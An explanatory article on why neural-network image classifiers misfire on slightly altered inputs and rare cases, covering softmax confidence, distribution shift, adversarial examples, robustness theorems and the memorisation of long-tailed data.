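# Why pattern-recognition software fails on small input changes and rare cases

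## What pattern-recognition software computes and what counts as failure

Pattern-recognition software takes an input such as a photograph, a sound recording or a laser scan of a street, and returns a category for it, like "pedestrian" or "stop sign". Most of it now consists of deep neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that an automatic procedure adjusts using examples. The idea goes back at least to 1957, when Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a small network that could learn to recognise patterns. The modern period began in 2012, when the network AlexNet clearly beat all earlier methods on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs labelled with the object they show. According to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), deep learning has cut the error rate on that benchmark from 26 percent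 to under 3 percent. Engineers now build such networks into cars, drones and medical scanners.

The same networks fail on inputs that give a person no trouble. They can give a wrong answer when an image is slightly altered, or when an unaltered image shows something that was rare or absent in the training examples. Either failure can come with a high confidence score, the number between 0 and 1 that the software attaches to its answer, so people can't judge from the score alone whether it is safe to act on the answer.

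### From pixels to an answer

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. It receives a colour photograph of 800 by 600 pixels as a list of 1.44 million whole numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel. If the camera moves a little, all of these numbers change. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), points out that a programmer can write down the steps for sorting a list but has no obvious way to do the same for recognising a cat. Developers therefore let the program learn from labelled pictures.

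The simplest version computes a score for each class by multiplying each pixel value by a number called a weight, adding up the products, and adding a constant called the bias. Each class has its own weights and bias. The lecture uses an imaginary four-pixel image with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the bias is 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. The scores for "dog" and "ship", calculated the same way with their own weights and biases, are 437.9 and 60.75 (the slide prints 61.95 for "ship", which leaves out the bias). Even for thumbnail images of 32 by 32 pixels and ten classes, this method needs 30,720 weights. A deep network stacks many such layers with a simple non-linear step between them, so that later layers weigh combinations of pixels instead of single ones. The network still outputs one raw score per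 class.

Raw scores can be any size, positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns them into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. For class k, with raw score s_k:

softmax output for k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_K))

Here exp(s) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power s, and K is the number of classes. Li and colleagues take a photograph of a cat and three classes:

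| Class | Raw score | exp(score) | Softmax output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (the right answer) | 3.2 | 24.5 | 0.13 |
| A wrong class | 5.1 | 164.0 | 0.87 |
| Another wrong class | −1.7 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The middle column adds up to about 188.7, and dividing each entry by that sum gives the last column. The classifier chooses the class with the largest score, a rule that Duke University's *Back-Propagation and Networks for Recognition* writes as "arg max". Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the same class has the largest score before and after. That class is the classifier's guess, which is wrong in this example. The class's softmax output, 0.87, usually serves as the confidence score.

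Softmax's outputs depend only on the gaps between raw scores, so adding ten to all three scores leaves the outputs unchanged. As the gap between the highest score and the others grows, the highest output quickly approaches 1. In the four-pixel example, softmax would give "dog" a confidence that matches 1 to more than 160 decimal places, even though the weights serve only to illustrate the arithmetic.

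The outputs also add up to 1 whatever the picture shows. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of a fish. It has no class for fish, so softmax still divides the full 1 between "cat" and "dog". Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch conclude in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024) that nobody should read a softmax output as the probability that the answer is right, because the formula assumes that every object belongs to a listed class. (Whether answers with a score of 0.87 are right 87 percent of the time is a separate question, called calibration.) This also applies to the object detectors in cars, which have to locate each object as well as classify it, since many of them use the same softmax scores.

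### Training, and what a test score measures

Training starts from pictures with known labels. For each one, a loss function measures how badly the classifier did, usually as the negative logarithm of the softmax output for the right class. The loss for the cat photograph above is 2.04, worse than the 1.10 an even three-way split would give. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss across all the examples, each of which normally counts the same. Abrecht and colleagues object that the standard loss therefore treats all confusions alike, although mistaking a person for road is far more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck.

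A classifier could do well on its training pictures by memorising them, so developers keep some data back. Li and colleagues recommend a split into three parts: training data to set the weights, validation data to choose between designs, and test data to use once, at the end. Developers publish the share of correct answers on the test data as the classifier's accuracy.

This guards against memorising, but a larger problem remains. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, observes that developers almost always draw the test data at random from the same pool as the training data. Test accuracy then estimates how often the classifier will be right on more pictures from that pool. If the pool contains no foggy pictures, test accuracy doesn't measure how well the classifier handles fog. If the pool contains only a few pictures of wheelchair users, errors on them barely affect the figure.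 For example, if ten of 10,000 test pictures show a wheelchair user and the classifier gets all ten wrong, those errors lower its accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point.

Test results can overstate performance even on ordinary inputs. Abrecht and colleagues warn of leakage, as when nearly identical frames from one video end up in both the training and the test data. Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, avoids this by assigning each city to only one part of the split. Mathematical bounds on the error for new inputs exist, but the National Academies note that they rest on assumptions that don't hold in practice.

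Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system learned from and those it receives in use. For example, a medical imaging system that learned from patients at a university hospital can have a higher error rate at a hospital that mostly treats military veterans. Distribution shift also affects control tasks. A racing drone that learned by trial and error beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but the human champions easily outperformed it after a modest change to the track.

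### Three departures from the expected input

A stop sign can illustrate all the ways an input may differ from what the developers expected.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that a person or a program has picked because it makes the system err, so it represents a worst case. The best-known examples alter a digital image directly. The National Academies reproduce a photograph of a school bus that AlexNet labels correctly, and a second version that looks identical to people but that AlexNet labels "ostrich". Researchers have also fooled vision systems with stickers on real objects. If someone puts stickers on a stop sign, the sign still means stop, but a car whose detector misses it may drive through the junction.

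A common corruption is an unintended change to the image, such as noise, blur, glare or bad weather. Fog may drift across the sign, for example, or the camera may compress the image too heavily. The right answer again stays the same, at least while enough of the sign remains visible. If the fog is so thick that nobody can read the sign, it would be unreasonable to blame the classifier for getting it wrong. The standard benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 computer-generated corruptions to ImageNet photographs, each at five severities. *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026) lists them in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital distortion), with 50,000 test images for each corruption at each severity.

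*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026), a paper on choosing test inputs, distinguishes corruptions, which the environment produces, from adversarial inputs, which an attacker produces. The distinction matters in practice because, as Lohn points out, attackers adapt to new defences and natural conditions such as snow do not.

The remaining kind of departure involves no alteration of the input. The camera works and the weather is fine, but the object in the road is rare or new. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters. When these vehicles appeared, many datasets contained no scooter riders, so a detector would generally label the rider a pedestrian, which is a poor guide to how fast the rider will move. Such cases have no original picture to compare with, so the right answer can't be described as "unchanged". The classifier's list of labels may include the right answer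 for a rare sight, such as "person" for a wheelchair user, but may not include it for an out-of-distribution input, which is of a kind that the training data did not contain. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a survey, calls the arrival of new classes a semantic shift and the arrival of inputs from a different setting a covariate shift. Unusual photographs can cause errors even when the object is on the list. ImageNet-A, for example, is a collection of natural, unaltered pictures that standard networks commonly get wrong.

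The boundaries are not sharp. A snow-covered sign is a corrupted input for software trained on Californian streets but an ordinary one for software trained on Norwegian ones. Usage also varies, and Lohn counts adversarial examples as one kind of out-of-distribution input. Still, the distinction helps in judging evidence. A researcher who adds fog to a picture already knows the right answer and can compare the two versions, but one who wants to study a rare case, such as scooter riders, has to find examples.

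### Brittle or gracefully degrading

Engineers call a system brittle if it performs well on expected inputs but much worse when those inputs change a little. They borrow the term from materials such as glass, which holds its shape under load until it shatters, whereas copper bends. A system degrades gracefully if its performance falls slowly as conditions get worse.

Abrecht and colleagues treat brittleness as a basic property of deep networks. A change that doesn't affect the meaning of a scene can cause a large change in the output. In one of their examples, pasting a guitar over a picture of a monkey causes the network to detect a person. In video, a detector may find an object in one frame and miss it in the next, although hardly anything has moved.

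Lohn disputes the label. He first objects that the networks don't perform especially well even on expected inputs, by the standards of aircraft or reactor software. His second objection is that performance falls gradually. He degraded a thousand ImageNet pictures in ten ways, such as blur, noise, darkening and blocked patches, at ten strengths each, and ran five standard networks on the results. Accuracy fell faster in some tests than in others, but in many the decline was gradual. He also cites Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser that got 5.15 percent of words wrong on clean recordings and 21.59 percent on noisy real ones, while human listeners went from 5.83 to 11.84 percent. Lohn calls the two declines comparable, which seems generous because the machine's error rate rose about fourfold and the listeners' about twofold. On speakers with Indian accents, however, the machine and the listeners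 had almost equal error rates.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Lohn's curves are averages. If each of a thousand pictures flips to a wrong answer at its own level of blur, the average declines smoothly even though each answer changes abruptly, and a car acts on individual answers. His test also used degradations that weren't designed to fool the network. He treats deliberate attacks as a partly separate matter, arguing that anyone can drain a car's brake fluid and nobody calls cars brittle for it. That is a fair point about certification, but a weaker one about how the software works.

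### When an error matters

Photo software that files a dog under "cats" has failed, but the user can correct the error in a second. The National Academies define a safety-critical system as one whose failure or malfunction can physically harm people, property or the environment. A system that acts on its most likely guess is most dangerous when an error has serious consequences, there is little time to catch it, and it is hard to undo.

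The car industry's standard for functional safety, ISO 26262, similarly rates hazards by severity, exposure (how likely the situation is) and controllability. According to Lohn, the standard requires its second-lowest level of assurance, B, for a life-threatening failure in a common situation if the driver can simply take control, and its strictest, D, if the driver cannot. The same recognition error therefore requires far more assurance when nobody is at the wheel. Handing over to a person works in many driver-assistance systems today, but not in a car with no steering wheel and a sleeping passenger. Exposure is easier to change, for example by restricting the vehicle to dry, sunny places.

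Classifier accuracy looks poor against such standards. The National Academies compared 97.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet with a common requirement of one error in a billion. The 97.0 percent figure probably counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the classifier's five highest scores. Lohn reported that the best classifiers in 2020 scored in the upper 80s when only their top guess counted. He also calculated that a system processing ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to fail only once in a thousand hours, the most lenient target in aviation.

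That calculation counts every misread image as a failure of the whole system, but real systems can tolerate some misreadings because they combine many frames and often several sensors. Some wrong answers are also harmless. Abrecht and colleagues mention a network that mistakes an unfamiliar sign requiring a stop for a different sign that also requires one. Wrong answers and accidents are separate events, and the evidence for each is different in kind.

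Theory can show that a failure must or cannot occur under stated assumptions, but the National Academies note that formal proofs of robustness so far cover only narrow classes of attack and do not scale to large networks. Experiments can identify the cause of a failure because the researcher controls what changes. Their results hold for the changes and objects tested, and nobody can check before deployment whether those resemble the new cases the system will encounter. Records from systems in service give failure rates under real conditions, but they include only the errors that operators notice and report. A report on a single accident can show how a wrong answer led to harm, but not how often this happens.

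## The theory of why a small change can flip the answer

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a barely visible change to a picture can make a deep network misclassify it. Given a picture and a wrong class, they searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network choose that class. They measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual pixel values. Finding the exact smallest change for a deep network is too hard, but an approximate search succeeded on every picture they tried. The school bus that AlexNet labels "ostrich" was one of their results. Across 64 such pictures, the typical change to a pixel value was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial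 example.

Random noise did far less damage than deliberate changes. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to pictures of handwritten digits, the digits became hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51 percent of them right. Deliberate changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

The deliberate changes computed for one network also caused errors in others. Changes computed for one digit-recognition network made a smaller, separately trained network misclassify 20.3 percent of the pictures, while somewhat stronger random noise caused no errors. Some changes also caused errors in networks trained on an entirely different set of pictures.

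Szegedy and colleagues imagined adversarial examples as rare "pockets" scattered among the correctly classified inputs. Random noise would hardly ever hit one, which would explain why it rarely changes the answer. But this picture doesn't explain why separately trained networks should have the same pockets.

### Many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simpler explanation that already applies to a classifier with a single layer, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most e and wants the score to fall. The attacker lowers every input with a positive weight and raises every input with a negative one. None of the effects cancel, so the score falls by

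e × (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_n|) = e × n × (mean absolute weight)

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the mean absolute weight is 0.01 and e = 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. Suppose the right class has a raw score of 9.1 and its only serious rival has 5.1. Softmax then gives the right class a confidence of 0.98. If its score falls by 5.9 to 3.2, its confidence drops to 0.13, although no pixel value has changed by more than one step.

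If the changes have random signs instead, most of their effects cancel. With weights that all have size 0.01, the score then typically moves by only about 0.015, nearly 390 times less. The direction of a change can therefore matter much more than its size.

A deep network isn't linear, but designers build it largely from linear pieces because that makes it easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected the same trick to work. Their "fast gradient sign method" first computes the gradient, which tells how strongly the loss responds to each pixel value, and then moves every value by e in the direction that raises the loss. That single step made one network misclassify 89.4 percent of a set of digits, at an average confidence of 97.6 percent. (They used e = 0.25 there, which people can see, though they can still read the digits.)

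Goodfellow and colleagues also tested rival explanations. When they increased the step gradually, the wrong answer held over a wide and unbroken range of step sizes, which suggests that the errors don't sit in small, isolated pockets. An ensemble of twelve networks still misclassified 91.1 percent of the digits when the attack targeted the whole ensemble, so the errors don't seem to be quirks that averaging would remove. On the linear account, the same altered input can fool different networks because networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights. When a one-layer classifier and a deep network both misread an altered digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6 percent of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that linearity doesn't explain every shared mistake.

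*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) presents evidence against the linear account. Many networks divide the space of inputs into regions, and their output is exactly linear within each region. If the linear account were literally true, a picture and its altered version should lie in the same region. The paper found that they lay in different regions, and that the path between them was less linear than paths in random directions. The paper calls this a falsification. It does refute the literal claim, but accumulation only requires the small effects to keep mostly the same sign along the path, which can happen even when the path crosses many regions. The success of one-step attacks suggests that it often does. Accumulation doesn't explain why training produces such steep directions.

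### Errors in noise imply errors nearby

Since networks tolerate so much random noise and so little deliberate change, the two look like separate problems. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that they are closely related. Take a correctly classified picture and add noise with standard deviation σ to each of its n values. Assume that the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes, is flat. Then only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the picture has. If the noise causes errors at a rate μ, it follows that

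distance to the nearest error = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability μ. For an error rate of 1 percent it is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. The noise is much longer because it changes all n values in the picture at once. Its typical length is σ√n, or about 39 for a picture with 150,528 values. A 1 percent error rate therefore implies an error about 167 times closer to the original picture than a typical noisy version is. For the smaller pictures in CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 3,072 values per picture, the noise has length 5.54 and the ratio is still more than 20.

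The same geometry explains why testing with random noise can be reassuring. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove that for an input near a flat boundary, the chance that a random change crosses the boundary shrinks exponentially as the number of values in the input grows. They found adversarial examples for about 90 percent of CIFAR-10 test pictures. When they tried 2,000 random changes on each of those pictures, up to five times as large as the successful attack, the classifier's answer changed at least once for only 2.6 percent of them.

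The formula assumes flatness, and Ford and colleagues tested that assumption. For several networks, they measured the noise level that produced a 1 percent error rate and then searched for the nearest error. Most results were close to the prediction, but the formula could be far off for individual pictures. For one CIFAR-10 picture, it predicted an error at distance 0.081 and the search found one at 0.159. For a photograph of a panda, it predicted 0.246 and the search found 0.189. A different search, which accepted any wrong class, found an error for the panda at only 0.024. Networks trained on adversarial examples also did not fit the formula. In one CIFAR-10 network, the errors were farther away than predicted, and a digit network resisted small deliberate changes without handling noise any better. The formula therefore works as a rule of thumb for networks trained in the ordinary way.

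A weaker result, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds without any assumption about the boundary. If noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy pictures lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. In the example above, that means at least half lie within 0.23 of an error. For a given error rate, a flat boundary keeps errors farthest from the typical noisy picture.

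This theorem doesn't cover the clean original. A classifier could err only on pictures more than 38.96 away from the original. About 1 percent of the noisy pictures would then be beyond that distance and most of the others just within it, but the original would be 38.96 from the nearest error. The measurements suggest that real networks aren't like this, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

### Patterns that predict the label but escape people

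In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) look for the cause in the pictures. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, such as how furry the picture looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, meaning that f(x) tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after the worst allowed change to each input. A useful feature that fails this second test is called non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, so it does not favour ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

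In their main experiment, they took a training picture, say of a dog, and picked another class, say cat. They changed the picture slightly until an ordinarily trained network classified it as a cat, then stored it with the label "cat". People still see a dog, so the label looks wrong to them. After doing this to the whole training set, they trained a new network from scratch on only these mislabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

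In one version, the new class was random. In the other, it followed a fixed rule, so that every dog was relabeled as a cat, for example. Under the fixed rule, a network that learned from the visible content would call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original, correctly labelled | 95.3% | 96.6% |
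| Altered, new label at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new networks did better than the 10 percent that guessing would get on CIFAR-10, so they had learned something true about cats from pictures of dogs, and they can only have learned it from the small alterations. The researcher Gabriel Goh examined whether the alterations also carried traces of visible cat features, and found that such leakage could account for a small amount of the accuracy in the random version. Leakage is a weaker objection to the fixed-rule version, where the visible content points to the wrong class.

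Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, using a network trained to resist attacks to build a set of pictures containing mainly the features that network relied on. Ordinary training on those pictures produced a network with good accuracy and substantial resistance to attack. This suggests that the vulnerability comes partly from the data, since the training method hadn't changed.

The theory also explains why adversarial examples can transfer between networks, because networks that learn from similar data pick up similar faint patterns. It doesn't explain every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't transfer, and a network trained on them learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights, and separates them from examples that use non-robust features. The patterns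 aren't always meaningless to people, either. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), averaging the changes computed for several networks revealed a recognisable frog shape.

### Accuracy against stability

If fragile patterns help a network to be accurate, giving them up should make it less accurate. Suppose a picture belongs to one of two classes, and one clearly visible feature indicates the right class 90 percent of the time. The picture also contains 10,000 independent faint features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.02 for one class and −0.02 for the other. Each faint feature alone barely helps to identify the class, but their sum indicates the right one 97.7 percent of the time. An attacker who shifts every faint feature by 0.04 toward the other class reverses all the means, and the sum is then right only 2.3 percent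 of the time. A classifier that has to withstand this attack must ignore the faint features, so it is right only 90 percent of the time.

Ilyas and colleagues prove a result of this kind for two classes that each form a bell-shaped cloud of points. But they also describe a very similar task where a perfectly accurate and perfectly stable classifier exists. On that task, ordinary training finds an equally accurate but fragile classifier, and only training against attacks finds the stable one. So accuracy and stability conflict only when the stable features aren't enough to classify accurately.

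Stable features are probably enough to classify photographs of everyday objects, since people supply the labels by looking at the pictures. It is still unclear whether a network can learn those features well enough from the examples it has, and the evidence is mixed. Training on adversarial examples lowered the error of one digit-recognition network in Goodfellow and colleagues' tests from 0.94 to 0.84 percent, but Ford and colleagues cite reports that it reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures.

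### Limits that hold for every classifier

Some theorists have asked whether any classifier could avoid the problem. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, consider all possible pictures with n values between 0 and 1, which together form a cube in n dimensions. A classifier assigns a class to every point of the cube. They take a class that covers no more than half of the cube, and write U for the highest density that this class's pictures reach anywhere. U is 1 if the pictures are spread evenly through the cube and grows as they crowd together. For a random picture of this class, the probability that it is either misclassified already or within distance ε of a different answer is at least

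1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

With U = 1 and ε = 1, this comes to 99.97 percent, in a cube that measures 388 from corner to corner when n is 150,528. This happens because, in high dimensions, a thin layer around any set that fills half of the cube contains nearly all the rest of it. The result holds for every classifier, regardless of its design or training.

The main reply is that natural pictures fill very little of the cube. Almost every point in it looks like television static, while neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. Suppose this similarity confines each value to a tenth of its range, given the values around it. The class then fills at most a fraction 1/10^150,528 of the cube, so U is at least 10^150,528, and the formula gives no guarantee for ε below about 235. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), an overview on the forum LessWrong, Zack M. Davis notes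 that two ImageNet pictures of this size typically differ by only about 130. If pictures were this concentrated, a classifier could be stable against any change that leaves the picture recognisable without contradicting the theorem.

Shafahi and colleagues note that if natural pictures lie on a thin surface inside the cube, U is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply directly. They suggest adding a little random noise so that the pictures fill some volume. However, the guarantee then covers the noisy pictures rather than the originals, and U remains enormous unless the noise is heavy. The theorem also doesn't apply to a classifier that may answer "don't know", although an attacker can still push pictures into that answer.

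Vulnerability does seem to depend on how widely the images are spread, as the theorem implies. Enlarging digit pictures by repeating each pixel adds dimensions, but Shafahi and colleagues prove that it does not make the task fundamentally more vulnerable. CIFAR-10 photographs have about as many values as digit pictures enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, yet software that classifies them is much easier to attack, even after training against attacks. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the photographs being more varied and so more widely spread. They conclude that the question in their title is "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and how a change is measured.

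Another reply is that a limit on every classifier would also apply to people, yet changes that fool networks usually don't change people's answers. Stable recognition therefore seems possible, at least for everyday objects and very small changes. But larger changes can affect people too. The LessWrong overview describes work by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, who trained networks to resist attacks and then computed changes that fooled even those networks. At length 30 or less, these changes also shifted the judgments of people who saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of length 30 had no effect. The direction of a change therefore matters for people as well, but the change has to be far longer than one that fools an ordinary network.

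### Stable networks that training does not find

Perhaps stable classifiers exist but training misses them, because being right almost everywhere is much easier than getting the whole decision boundary right. The same overview gives an example from Justin Gilmer and colleagues, in which one class consists of points on a sphere of radius 1 and the other of points on a sphere of radius 1.3 around the same centre. Distance from the centre separates the classes perfectly. A network trained on a million points made no errors on ten million random test points, yet its boundary was wrong along most of its axes, so it misclassified some points on the spheres.

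In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) prove a theorem of this kind for networks made of ReLUs, a common type of unit that passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. If the developer fixes the number and width of the layers in advance, there are infinitely many two-class tasks for which, with enough data, three things hold with high probability. Some network of the chosen size classifies all the training and validation data correctly. Every network of that size is unstable, in that a tiny change to at most two input values spoils its answer on several of the examples. Some network of a different size is both accurate and stable.

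Bastounis and colleagues conclude that neither training on adversarial examples nor adding data can remove the instability while the network's size stays fixed, and that any gain in stability reduces accuracy. Their proof fits well with the relabelling experiment, since the successful network uses a feature that predicts the label well but is unstable.

The theorem's conditions limit what it means for cameras. The proof constructs its own tasks and doesn't establish that recognising photographs is one of them. It also needs far more data than the digit benchmark's 60,000 training pictures. For a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, guaranteeing even one unstable example takes about a billion examples, multiplied by an unspecified constant C. The theorem guarantees that the stable network withstands changes only up to a limit that shrinks with the fourth power of the amount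 of data. With a million examples and C = 1, that limit is below 10⁻²⁴, far less than any camera could record. So the theorem shows that good test results and instability can go together even when a better network exists, but it doesn't explain the attacks on real networks.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, suggest that networks may be too small. A model needs roughly one adjustable parameter per training example to fit them all. They prove that it needs about d times as many to fit them smoothly, so that the output never changes steeply, where d is the number of values in each input. That is about 47 million parameters for 60,000 digit pictures with 784 values each, and about 150 billion for a million pictures with 150,528 values each.

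The proof assumes that the weights aren't extremely large and that the data satisfy isoperimetry, which roughly means that a slowly varying function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Data from a high-dimensional bell-shaped distribution satisfy isoperimetry, but photographs may not. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption and concludes that a number of parameters proportional to the number of examples, without the factor d, may be enough. In either case, a network must be large enough to fit its data smoothly, but size doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will find the smooth fit.

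### Features that share neurons

Since 2025, several papers have developed an explanation based on how networks store what they learn. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction instead of its own neuron, which researchers call superposition. For example, two neurons can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. Because these directions aren't perpendicular, the reading for one feature also includes −0.5 times the strength of each of the others.

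Small overlaps between many features can add up inside the network, just as small changes to many pixels add up at the input. Suppose 1,000 features each overlap with "stop sign" by 0.05. If a change to the picture activates each of them at a strength of only 0.02, with the sign that lowers the "stop sign" reading, the reading falls by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1. That could cancel a stop sign detected at full strength.

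*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tests the idea by narrowing a layer in small networks, which forces features to share dimensions. It concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary. It also suggests why attacks transfer between networks. Correlations in the data influence which features overlap, so networks trained on similar data have similar weak directions.

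Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition might be the main cause. They point out that networks trained to resist attacks have neurons that are easier to interpret, as one would expect if fewer features shared each neuron.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Arora et al., September 2026), a review, is more cautious. It reports that vulnerability to changes of up to a tenth of the average input's length more than tripled as superposition formed, and that vulnerability had a correlation of about 0.99 with an estimate of how many features share each dimension. But it notes that the formula for the worst attack doesn't establish superposition as the cause, because the formula depends only on how the final score responds to the input, and networks with different internal directions can respond in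 the same way.

### Which accounts compete

The evidence on where adversarial examples lie favours the accumulation theory over the pocket theory. If they lay in isolated pockets, it would be hard to explain why one step in a suitable direction usually produces one, or why the same change fools several networks. The accumulation theory is compatible with the noise formula because the formula assumes a flat boundary, which a linear classifier has.

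Non-robust features and superposition are rival explanations for why a network responds so strongly to directions that people ignore, which accumulation doesn't explain. If the cause is superposition, where features are crowded together, giving the network more room should make it less vulnerable. More room wouldn't remove the vulnerability if the cause is non-robust features, because those faint patterns in the data really do predict the label. Interference alone doesn't easily explain the relabelling experiment, because it isn't obvious why accidental overlaps inside one network should help another learn to recognise real cats, unless both networks overlap in the same places. The two causes can also operate together, and Ilyas and colleagues explicitly allow for others.

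The claim that instability is inevitable conflicts with the claim that stable solutions exist but training misses them, if both are about the same pictures and the same size of change. Human vision is good evidence that stable solutions exist for photographs and very small changes. Larger networks or different training could therefore help in that case, though none of these theorems guarantees that a particular network will become stable.

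## The theory of why rare cases are learned badly and counted slowly

A network that withstood every small change to a picture could still fail on a wheelchair user if its training pictures had shown only one. When examples are scarce, the network has little to learn from, and its failures occur too rarely for developers to measure their rate.

### Why accuracy requires memorising

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats each class as a mixture of subgroups. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species, shown close up, among leaves or against the sky. A few subgroups are common and many are rare, so some appear only once in a training set and others not at all.

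Feldman argues that accuracy requires memorisation, which developers usually regard as a fault. He defines an example's memorisation score over many training runs, some with the example and some without it. The score is the share of runs with the example that label it correctly, minus the share of runs without it that do. A score near 1 means that the classifier gets the label right only because the example was in its training set.

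Suppose one picture in a training set of 50,000 looks like none of the others. It may come from a subgroup that makes up about one in 50,000 of all pictures, in which case learning its label will help with later pictures from that subgroup. It may also be an oddity that will never recur, or have the wrong label. The learner can't tell which from one picture. In long-tailed data, subgroups about this rare together make up a large share of all inputs, so a learner does best by memorising all the single examples, including the useless ones.

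Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 training examples. The subgroups follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 percent of the examples are the only ones from their subgroups, and each of those subgroups has an expected frequency of 0.47/50,000. If there are ten equally common classes, a learner that ignores these single examples and guesses their classes will get nine-tenths of them wrong. That raises its error rate on new inputs by 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points. Even the best possible learner gets about 15 percent of new inputs wrong, because it has to guess when an input comes from a subgroup it never saw.

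Training methods that limit memorisation should therefore harm rare subgroups most. Feldman cites results for differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one example can affect the trained network. It reduced accuracy from 99.2 to 98 percent on handwritten digits and from 92.8 to 82.7 percent on photographs of house numbers. Other work found larger losses for poorly represented groups.

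The argument assumes that most labels are correct and that many subgroups are too distinct for a network to infer one's label from the others. A network that can infer these labels doesn't need to have seen every subgroup.

### The test on real pictures

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) looked for the predicted effect in three standard picture collections. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on each of the two smaller collections, giving each network a random 70 percent of the training pictures. Any given picture was therefore missing from the training data of about 30 percent of the networks, and they could compare those networks with the rest. Retraining without each picture in turn would have taken millions of training runs.

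They then searched for pairs of one training picture and one test picture from the same class. The training picture had to have a memorisation score of at least 0.25, and including it in training had to raise accuracy on the test picture by at least 15 percentage points.

| | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
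| Different test pictures in those pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test pictures that depend on a single training picture | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

The theory predicts few pairs for digits, because digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples. For CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang also removed all the training pictures in the pairs, at most 1,015 out of 50,000. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1 to 73.5 percent. Accuracy on the 888 affected test pictures fell from 72.1 to 45.4 percent, and this drop accounts for nearly the whole overall loss.

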